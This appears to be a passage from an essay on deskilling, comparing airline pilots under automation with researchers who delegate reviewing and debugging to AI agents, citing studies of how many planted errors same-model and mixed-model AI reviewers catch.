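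Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested review more directly. A model wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. The second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different, since two reviews by it alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also could not verify most of the records for the same-model reviews, and excluded one run for that reason.

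Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment. They would probably find more errors, but if Kim and colleagues are right, they may also be more alike in the errors they miss.

Reviewers also need access to the code and data to check whether a paper's results match its experiments. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found that AI reviewers could not detect mismatches because they read only the text, so they would not have noticed if every supporting experiment had been fabricated.

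A human colleague is less likely to share a model's blind spots, but may adopt them after seeing the agent's answer before forming a view. Colleagues who all delegate to the same agents could also lose the same skills, leaving none of them a good backup for the others. Review therefore gives researchers an advantage over pilots, but a much smaller one if the reviewers use the same model, see only the finished result or read the agent's explanation first.

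### The hand-eye result

Pilots keep most of their hand-eye skill, but that skill has no clear counterpart in research. The nearest equivalents are probably typing and finding one's way around a code editor, which nobody worries much about losing. Debugging and planning experiments are more like navigating without the flight management computer or diagnosing a failed instrument, two tasks at which the 747 pilots made serious errors.

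Some research skills might be as durable as hand-flying if they provide the same continuous feedback. Reading a training curve as it updates may be one of them, but nobody has measured how long researchers keep that skill without practice. Most debugging provides no such feedback, because a program can run for days without any sign that it is computing the wrong thing.

Airline pilots also get some manual practice during takeoffs and landings, whereas a researcher who delegates all debugging gets no debugging practice. The hand-flying results are therefore not a good reason for labs to expect that their researchers will still be able to debug after years of delegation.
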